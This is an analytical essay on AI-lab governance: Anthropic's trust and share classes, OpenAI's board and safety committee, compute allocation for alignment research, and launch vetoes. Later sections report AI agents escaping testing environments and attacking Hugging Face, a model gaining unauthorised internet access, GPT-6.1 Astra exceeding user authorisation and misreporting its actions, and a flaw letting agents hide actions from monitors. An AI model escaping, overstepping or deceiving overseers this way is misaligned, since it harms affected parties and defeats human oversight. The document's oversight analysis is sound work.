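A special class of shares, Class T, let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The forum post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* quotes an earlier charter that set the last stage for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the post concluded that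 the trust probably had its majority already. That may have been premature, since the eight months began only when the board made its determination, and the trust did not yet elect most of the board.

Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in extreme events, for example if executives were about to rush a dangerous model to market without testing it carefully. It did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

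### Five classes of share

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of shares for seven of its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company argued that the seven were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. With the new class, Anthropic has five kinds of share. The table draws on Anthropic's prospectus and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). "General votes" are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

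| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One vote per share, and at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |
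| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Class F always carries 50.1 percent of general votes, however many shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to replace a director, three want to keep her and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 60 to 40 to replace her, Class F also splits 60 to 40 and she loses her seat.

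The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6 percent of the general vote after the sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When all seven agree, they therefore control about 61 percent of that vote.

Founder control can end if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days and a further 450 days then pass. Anthropic would then take back the Class F share without paying for it, and Class A holders would elect the directors outside the trust's control. They could not replace all of those directors at once, because the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported. Class T has no expiry date.

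The final prospectus kept this division between the founders' votes and the trust's. In early November Anthropic had updated its accounts, which showed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Just before trading began, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) put the company's expected value at more than $1.4 trillion, 30 times the value of the next-largest listed public benefit corporation, the software maker Veeva Systems.

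### A delayed release, step by step

Suppose the board has seven seats and the trust has filled four of them. Anthropic has finished a model that would raise its revenue by a tenth. At the third quarter's rate of revenue, waiting three months would cost $1.7 billion in sales. The four Class T directors want to wait for an alignment experiment on the model to finish, and the other three want to release it now.

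If the board votes 4 to 3 to wait and the chief executive refuses to carry out the decision, the board can dismiss him. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust could not dismiss him itself, because it exercises its authority by choosing directors.

Public shareholders who object to a delay cannot remove a Class T director. They also lack the votes to replace the other three directors unless a majority of the founders supports them or the founders are deadlocked, so their practical option is to sell. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, so shareholders could hardly claim that a delay was unforeseeable.

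Four founders could use the Class F share to replace the three general directors. If those directors already favoured release, replacing them would not change the result, because the side favouring release would still lose 4 to 3. The founders would also need one of the trust's seats.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that a founder-controlled board committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. If that seat came open and the founders got a director they liked, the vote would become 4 to 3 for release. Fried considers the trust's authority "watered down" but does not think the changes fundamentally alter how Anthropic is governed. He may be right about most board business, but on a board of seven, the trust's four directors must all vote together to prevail when the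 other three disagree.

A vacancy could have a similar effect. The trust is entitled to a majority of the authorised seats, so if one of its four seats were empty, the vote would be 3 to 3 and a motion to delay would normally fail.

If one of their directors changes sides, the trustees can remove that director and elect another, but they would first have to agree among themselves. One of the five trustee seats was empty in October 2026, so the other four could have split evenly. Choosing a new director could also take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trust is therefore much better placed to support directors who have already voted for caution than to stop a launch that its own directors have approved.

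### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The founders could also try to change the trust's powers. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to do this under the 2023 rules. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority increased as the trust gained power.

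Critics focused on the last of these and argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the full terms, and shareholders could apparently overrule, alter or abolish the trust. This was a good objection at the time, because if a few large investors could assemble the votes, the trustees could do only what those investors tolerated, and outsiders could not check whether this was the case.

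The 2026 share structure resolves the part of the objection that concerns investors. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, and buyers of Class A shares will be in the minority as long as Class F lasts. But insiders may be able to overrule the trust, as critics feared investors would. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can do so if the employees join them.

Other features of the structure make this reading plausible. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry no financial rights and vote only on certain limited matters, so Anthropic must have wanted its staff to vote separately on some decision. Changing the trust's powers would be an obvious candidate. Libnanews also reports that Class T has its own conditions for amendment, which suggests that the founders cannot rewrite it with an ordinary 50.1 percent vote. Mowshowitz's claim is broader than Fried's,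 which concerns one appointment, and both may be correct.

If Mowshowitz is right, "powerless" is too strong, because the trust can resist investors, and it can resist the founders when employees take its side. It would be weakest if employees sided with the executives, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but those who own shares would lose money from a delay, as would the founders. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, which would be worth nearly $20 billion at the expected valuation. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that, which would leave about $4 billion.

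Formally overriding the trust would still be harder than a staff revolt. The founders would have to call and win a vote, and a listed company would probably have to explain to its shareholders why it was taking away an independent trust's powers.

Anthropic has responded to the criticism by saying that it always intended the trust as an experiment. In 2023 it said that such arrangements rarely work at the first attempt and that it was not yet ready to recommend this one to other companies. It called the shareholder override a "failsafe" in case the trustees went wrong. The concern is real, because trustees who pick their own successors could become incompetent or eccentric, and somebody needs a way to replace them.

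However, the designers also said that the trust should become harder to change as AI grew more powerful. If Fried is right, the 2026 changes weakened it. Under the 2023 rules, a material reduction in the trust's rights needed the consent of either the trustees or a supermajority of shareholders. So presumably either the trustees agreed to the weakening or shareholders imposed it. Either is a reasonable way for an experiment to end, but researchers who had relied on the trust would want to know which happened.

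### What the trust has done

Most of the trust's visible work has been choosing people. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving in October 2026. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined later, followed by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, in June 2026 and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. Anthropic had also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, citing his experience in law and international affairs, but he was no longer a trustee by late October.

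Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership supports his view. Christiano was an alignment researcher, but none of the four trustees in October came from that field. Bernanke and Fontaine may be very good at noticing when executives are rationalizing a decision, but they would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic had ended an alignment project because the idea had failed or because another team wanted the project's chips.

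The directors elected by the trust include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, The Standard reported. Neither is an alignment researcher, but drug companies wait years for test results before they sell anything, so Narasimhan has useful experience for a director who may have to delay a model.

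The trust also advises the board and Anthropic's leaders on reducing the risks of AI. This advice is private, so outsiders cannot judge how often Anthropic follows it. The trustees do not seem to have publicly opposed any of the company's decisions, even in February 2026, when Anthropic removed a promise to pause development from its written rules for handling dangerous models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They may have agreed with the change, or objected in private and lost.

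Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the share sale, but few of the managers asked about the company's governance. He told The New York Times that Anthropic would choose safety over making money, and that this might put some investors off. If the managers who called him had not considered that Anthropic might make this choice, the trust's first open conflict with investors could be harsh.

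### What reaches the research budget

The trust's most useful power over research is probably its right to information, since it does not set budgets or assign chips. Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Neither reason would justify withholding a summary of how Anthropic uses its compute.

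The trustees could therefore ask every quarter how many chip-hours went to long-horizon alignment research, whether researchers got new chips or old ones, and how often managers turned down their requests. They could press the directors to set a minimum share of chip-hours for this research and replace any trustee-elected director who refused. This would take a trustee only a few hours each quarter, but there is no public sign that the trustees have tried it.

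The directors' legal duties offer less protection. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, but Anthropic's must still balance it against shareholders' interests. An Anthropic director could weigh both properly and still vote to halve a research programme because the money would earn more elsewhere.

The founders have much more direct influence over the budget than the trustees do. According to Financial Express, Tom Brown is the chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer and Christopher Olah leads interpretability research. Olah's position is more secure than Sutskever's was at OpenAI, because he holds a seventh of the controlling vote and would keep it even if he gave away 98 percent of his shares. As long as the founders want to fund interpretability, no group of investors can elect a board that will close it down.

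That protection depends on the founders' own priorities. They also have to run a company with $895.4 billion in compute commitments, by Rijo's account of the amended filing, and they will feel product pressure as strongly as any executive. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, told The New York Times that the founders are "accountable to themselves". If Olah lost an argument with Brown over chips, he would need at least three other founders to direct the Class F vote. Even with their support, he could use it only to change some of the directors, which would not directly get his team the chips.

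## From the boardroom to the allocation of computing power

Directors can replace a company's leaders, but an alignment researcher who needs chips deals with people several levels below the board. Those levels are best documented at OpenAI, because journalists have described how it divides its chips, and directors and a former employee testified about its safety oversight in the Musk v. Altman trial.

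Suppose an alignment team at OpenAI asks for 1,000 chips for a year to study whether training removes deception from a model or only hides it. The reporting lets us trace most of the steps this request would go through at the company.

### The route of a request

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors, who choose the chief executive and presumably approve the annual budget and the largest contracts, as most boards do. Boards usually meet a few times a year and rely on papers that executives prepare. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has more than a million chips, so this request is for less than a thousandth of them. The directors might see how much compute went to research as a whole, but they probably wouldn't see this team's share.

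Altman, as chief executive, decides how hard the company pushes its products. He can change course on any day, as he did with the "code red" of December 2025, in response to evidence such as user numbers or a rival's test scores. Directors would probably hear about a change that large, but executives would have little reason to tell them which research teams lost chips because of it. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. The invented team could learn little about its priority from that assurance.

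Top executives can also close a team. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that AGI Readiness would close. Piedmont Exedra reported that the team's members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she saw no openings for the work she wanted to do and left. It is unclear whether the directors voted on any of these closures or only heard about them afterwards.

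If the team survives, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have to weigh the team's request for computing power against other research. They presumably rely on a proposal, some early results and their own view of where AI is heading. Chen told the Financial Times that OpenAI had "hundreds of bottom-up projects exploring long-horizon questions". Another person said in the same report, carried by The Irish Times, that "it becomes increasingly political" for researchers outside the central teams, but Chen disputed this.

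No board could review hundreds of projects. Chen says that foundational research gets most of OpenAI's compute, but a director who heard only that would not know whether alignment received a tenth of it or half a percent.

Even senior researchers can lose at this stage. Jerry Tworek wanted to work on continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training, and resigned after OpenAI refused him compute. Pachocki preferred the existing architecture of language models, according to Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. The dispute became public because Tworek was prominent. A junior researcher who was refused compute would probably choose another project, and the board would not hear about it.

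The leaders turn their choices into a compute budget, which OpenAI was reassessing every quarter when Kahn investigated the Superalignment team in 2024. A report on chip use wouldn't show the requests that managers refused between budgets, because refused experiments use no chips.

An approved job still has to wait for free machines. On a shared cluster, software typically starts jobs in order of priorities set by managers, and may interrupt one when a more urgent job arrives. If the alignment team's jobs can run only 60 percent of the time, its 1,000 chips do the work of 600. The budget would still show 1,000 chips, and because the software applies the priorities automatically, directors would have no new management decision to question.

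### Why so little reaches the directors

For a time, Sutskever was both a leader of the Superalignment team and a member of the board. One of Kahn's sources said the team was already short of chips then. If so, having a leader on the board was not enough to get the team the computing power the company had publicly pledged.

Each loss can also be too small to bring to a board. Suppose the invented team gets its 1,000 chips, and every two weeks managers permanently move 3 percent of what it has left to something urgent. The first transfer takes 30 chips and later ones take fewer. After a year the team has about 450. A manager could defend each transfer, and a director who complained about 30 chips would look foolish, but together the transfers have taken more than half of the team's chips.

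Legal rights to information don't solve this problem. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sees whatever safety information the company's board sees. If executives never prepare a report on alignment compute for the board, Kolter won't see one either. He can still ask for one, but he has to suspect a problem first.

Kolter's testimony suggests that the SSC's questions work well when a model is waiting for approval. The SSC formally requested two delays, and he said it had "many other times" asked for information or more data before a final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. Executives have a strong reason to answer quickly when a launch depends on it, but no such reason when asked why an alignment team is still waiting for chips.

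Directors also depend on what executives themselves know. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. By the company's own account, it realised what had happened only after Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. But if executives can overlook a cyberattack by their own models, they can easily overlook a shortage of chips in one research team.

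According to Tech Brew, the board's investigation into the allegations behind Altman's 2023 dismissal produced no written report. David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano, who joined the board in 2026, therefore have no full account from the investigators of how executives kept the earlier board informed.

A defender of board control could reply that directors shouldn't be allocating chips, because they would probably choose experiments badly and their constant intervention would slow research. A board that appoints a chief executive who values alignment can influence thousands of decisions without seeing any of them. This is a good argument for choosing the chief executive carefully, but directors still need some way to find out whether their choice is working.

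Directors also need to understand what they find. Campbell testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. She also said that OpenAI became "a product focused organization" over time, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that she had never been an executive or a director, so her testimony is better evidence of how the change looked to staff than of what the board knew. Christiano, who has run an alignment team, has since joined the Foundation's board.

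### What "safety and security" covers

If the directors did learn that managers planned to take the invented team's chips, their duties under OpenAI's restructuring agreements would differ greatly depending on whether they treated the plan as a safety decision or an ordinary budget decision. For a safety decision, they would have to ignore shareholders' interests, and the SSC would have a right of approval.

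The California memorandum describes these protections in different terms. The directors' duty to consider only the mission applies broadly, to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The SSC's role is to oversee safety and security "processes and practices" in "model development and deployment". Its approval right covers company actions relating to safety and security "as described above", which seems to refer to those processes and practices. So a decision might fall under the directors' duty but outside the committee's approval right.

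| Decision | If the terms cover only processes for developing and deploying models | If they cover anything that seriously affects the safety of present or future models |
|---|---|---|
| Release a new model | Covered | Covered |
| Resume tests after agents escape | Covered | Covered |
| Switch off monitoring during training | Covered | Covered |
| Move an alignment team's chips to a product launch | Probably not covered | Covered if the loss is large enough |
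| Close a four-year alignment programme | Probably not covered | Covered |

OpenAI's account of its safety work, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), fits the narrower reading. It describes reviews at three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage the company judges whether its safeguards are enough for what a model can do and what it can access, and the SSC may oversee that judgement. "Research" here means training, testing and using models in sandboxes. None of the stages includes a decision about how much compute to give long-horizon alignment research.

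The memorandum also says that the approval right should be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. No public evidence suggests that the SSC approved research budgets then, so OpenAI could argue that the SSC has no right to approve them now.

A lawyer arguing for the broader reading could start with the phrase "model development". Developing a model includes making it behave as intended, and alignment research supplies methods for doing that. The memorandum also gives the SSC's chair information about the safety of AGI, which shows that its drafters had future systems in mind. OpenAI's post says that the ability to understand, align and secure models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities, which the company could hardly achieve for long without alignment research.

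The broader reading is hard to limit. Nearly every large purchase of chips affects safety somehow, and OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed that its directors must ignore shareholders whenever they buy a data centre. One workable limit would use OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments it has introduced to show that a model is safe enough for its planned use. If the company expects a future safety case to depend on an alignment programme, closing that programme should count as a safety decision. This limit would leave exploratory work unprotected if no safety case yet relies on it, including much long-horizon research.

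OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing its contract with the Foundation covering the SSC's approval right, as Not For Private Gain has asked. The company has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". California's attorney general may already know more than the public, because the memorandum entitles him to promptly receive the contract and any important amendments.

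### What foundation-owned companies show

Nonprofits that control large businesses are common in Denmark, where foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies with other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

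These results support the idea that a foundation can be a patient owner, but part of the difference may come from which companies foundations own. Founders tend to leave a business to a foundation after it has succeeded, and successful businesses are more likely to survive anyway. OpenAI also has heavy losses and lacks the cautious finances of the Danish companies.

The link with research spending is harder to establish. Foundation-owned companies carry out a large share of Denmark's private research, but much of this takes place at drug makers, which would have to spend heavily on research under any owner. High total spending also isn't evidence that managers protected slow projects from more urgent ones. Even if a foundation owned a company for a century, the company's executives could still move researchers between projects every quarter.

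*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each foundation's board was from its company's management. Companies with more separation performed better financially, perhaps because their foundations' directors could judge them more objectively. OpenAI's overlapping boards have little such separation.

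The study measured financial performance, so it cannot show that more separation would help alignment research. More separation might even leave directors knowing less about how the company uses its chips, unless they had their own staff to find out.

### Closing the gap

As far as outsiders know, the SSC has no staff of its own to oversee the company. OpenAI may have lent the committee some employees without announcing it, but they would eventually return to the managers whose decisions they had checked. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's funding, personnel and access to technology, so that outsiders can follow them from year to year.

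Outside assessors could supply some of the missing information. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see internal resources such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible. The reported examples do not include compute budgets or refused requests for compute. An assessor might therefore find a fault in a model without learning that the team best able to fix it had lost its computing power.

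The Foundation could hire two or three full-time analysts with access to the cluster's records to do much of this work. Each quarter, they could send the SSC a report comparing the chips promised to alignment teams with the computing time those teams received. Managers would have to log refused requests separately, since the cluster has no record of them.

The directors would also need a figure to compare with the report. Each year they could approve a minimum amount of compute for long-horizon alignment research and require a board vote before managers cut it by more than 10 percent in total. In the earlier example, the fourth transfer, after about eight weeks, would require a vote because it would bring the team's total loss to 11.5 percent of its chips. Managers could still deal with short emergencies, but they could not halve the programme's compute without a board vote.

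OpenAI's corporate governance guidelines are already a suitable place for such a rule. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend them, so executives could not quietly remove a research line. But the nine directors who sit on both boards could approve its removal, and an amendment to the guidelines, unlike a change to the company's mission, does not by itself require 21 days' notice to the attorney general.

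A direct reporting route would help with problems that don't show up in the numbers. The head of alignment research could meet the SSC every quarter without other executives present, and appeal to it when a refusal threatened a whole programme. Internal auditors in many large companies report to a board committee for a similar reason. The SSC should also have to approve that person's dismissal, because executives could otherwise replace anyone who used the route.

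The attorney general is another check. Under the memorandum, senior company officials must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year. His staff could put the alignment usage report on the agenda. However, the California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents mostly with public material and redacted messages, so a voluntary request for compute records might produce little. The complaint names both the company and the Foundation as defendants, which gives the Foundation's directors a reason to ask for those records themselves.

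## Power to stop a release

A board will usually hear about the launch of a new model, though it may never hear that an alignment team has lost its chips. A launch is also easier to stop than gradual budget cuts, because somebody has to approve a launch on a particular day. AI companies have therefore created several kinds of launch veto, which allow a committee, officer or written policy to delay or stop a release.

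A board committee can overrule executives, but its members work part-time and know mostly what executives tell them. Employees in an internal review group know the models much better, but their managers can reassign them. A written safety framework specifies which safeguards a model needs based on its measured capabilities. The company sets these requirements before anyone is committed to a launch date, but it can usually change them later.

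### Board committees

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the original members, so he helped review his own company's launches. Five senior employees also belonged to it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, and by April 2025 only two of them still had similar jobs at OpenAI. In September 2024, the company announced that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter would chair it.

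OpenAI's restructuring agreements of October 2025 let the committee halt a release. But Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (*OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

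The two delays that Kolter described in the Musk trial are a partial answer to Weissman. Not For Private Gain found them encouraging but pointed out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its power. The committee may have held back an important model for months, or a minor one for a few days. Kolter reported no resistance, which could mean that executives respect the committee, or that neither delay mattered much to them.

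### Internal review groups

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models before they went out. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model, but later confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

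The joint board could review the test only if somebody brought it to the board. Microsoft already had the model, so its engineers could start a trial in one country without asking the board. The board would have had more control if the release software had blocked deployment of a model until a board member entered an approval.

OpenAI's review group is the Safety Advisory Group. In April 2025 a company spokesperson told Obsolete that the group had taken over all safety governance and that its leaders would serve one-year terms. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired it and oversaw decisions about which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI's published framework did not name the group's members.

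Rotation brings in fresh judgement, as OpenAI said it intended, but it also means that a chair who blocks an important launch will soon need another job from the same managers. The Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, had already lost two heads in less than a year. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring to work on health care. Candela described this as a return to hands-on work, so his move is not evidence that anyone forced him out.

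A review group can also keep its veto but lose the time to use it well. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that this wasn't a "very fair" description and that the company's safety practices were still rigorous. If the report was right, reviewers had to approve or reject models with much less evidence.

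### Written frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop developing a model once it reaches a "Critical" level of capability in certain fields. The April 2025 version doesn't specify the safeguards that would allow development to continue, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but it still had not updated the framework. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained. OpenAI had also published a narrower framework in May 2026 to comply with California and European law.

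OpenAI could reasonably reply that engineers design better safeguards for a model they have tested than for one they can only imagine. But a company that sets the conditions after building a valuable model already knows what it will give up by meeting each one.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

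Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without similar safeguards. It said careless developers would set the pace of development, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Long-horizon alignment researchers at a company that falls behind may no longer have the most advanced models to study.

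Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, told Time magazine that he understood the change but worried that without fixed limits, danger might grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new condition would also be weak if every company adopted it, because a promise to pause only when well ahead would bind at most one company at any time, and none in a close race.

The change ended Anthropic's promise to pause, and the publication Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". However, OpenAI voluntarily paused training twice within the next eight months.

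### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

Soon after OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and announced four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

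On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority and staff had not contained the model by other means, they missed the target by about two hours.

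OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

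In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Neither Rai nor Mint mentions the SSC, so the decision may have come from an internal group or from executives.

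These decisions are better evidence of restraint than any written policy, because OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue. *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, cites the September pause as an example of a costly safety decision. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI described this as "a real competitive cost", though the company didn't give a figure.

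But as far as the public record shows, OpenAI's own managers began each pause and decided when to end it. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September mention no order from the SSC. When pauses are voluntary, a company can also decide against one, as Anthropic did that August. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

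Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. So Anthropic still slowed down after dropping its promise to pause, but nobody outside the company could have required it to.

### Why a veto does not protect a research budget

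Suppose a committee delays a model's release from March to May because the model sometimes lies about what it has done. The company can satisfy the committee by training the model until it passes the tests it failed. Finding out why models lie about their work might take three years, and the veto doesn't require anyone to study the question. Once the model is on sale, the committee no longer has any power over the people who could have studied that question.

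A veto can take time away from long-horizon research, because the people who are best at judging whether a model is safe often do that research too. A company with 40 alignment researchers who each work 48 weeks a year has 1,920 working weeks. If it makes eight releases a year, and each one takes ten researchers six weeks of testing and repairs, releases use 480 of those weeks, or a quarter. If the company doubles its pace to sixteen releases a year, they use half.

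| | Eight releases a year | Sixteen releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Working weeks spent on releases | 480 (25%) | 960 (50%) |
| Working weeks left for research | 1,440 | 960 |
| Average stretch of research if all 40 take turns | 18 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Researchers never interrupted if a fixed group does the release work | 30 | 20 |

The interruptions may do more harm than the lost research time, because an eighteen-month experiment is hard to run in short stretches. If everyone takes turns, each researcher works on two releases a year at the slower pace and has 36 weeks left for research, in stretches that average 18 weeks. At the faster pace, each works on four releases and has 24 weeks left, in stretches that average six. Research time falls by a third and the average stretch by two-thirds.

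A stricter committee would create more release work. If it sent back two of the eight releases and each needed the same ten people for another four weeks, release work would rise to 560 person-weeks, or 29 percent. The extra work might be well worth doing, but with a fixed staff budget it would take time away from long-horizon research.

The company could instead have a permanent group of ten people do all the release work, so that the other 30 wouldn't be interrupted. To double its release pace without interrupting them, it would have to hire ten more people. Even then, when an important launch was in trouble, managers would want their best alignment researchers to work on it, whichever group they were in. A committee could help by asking, before it approved a faster release schedule, who would do the extra testing.

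A pause doesn't automatically free up researchers' time either. OpenAI's security work in August required "substantial engineering work" and delayed frontier research. Alignment experiments that let the most capable models use tools presumably had to stop too, at least until their environments were secure. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, which would have shortened the interruption.

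When a company pauses a training run, a rule could also give the idle chips to long-horizon research projects that are ready to start and safe to run. Pausing a run on 10,000 chips for two weeks frees as much computing time as a team with 1,000 chips uses in 20 weeks. Without such a rule, managers are free to use the chips for customers or for other models.

### The cost of monitoring

Monitoring has become a large part of the safety work tied to releases. OpenAI's new system inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated in August that this takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks.

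The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said how much of its total compute the system covered, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute the system itself uses. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, sets aside 10 for safety, and has to monitor 30 units of inference. If monitoring takes 6 units, 4 are left for all other safety work. If monitored inference grows to 50 units, monitoring at the same rate uses the entire safety budget, even though nobody has decided to cut alignment research.

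OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each new frontier model will probably be at least that capable, so more of the company's work will need monitoring even if the rule stays the same. In August, OpenAI also extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

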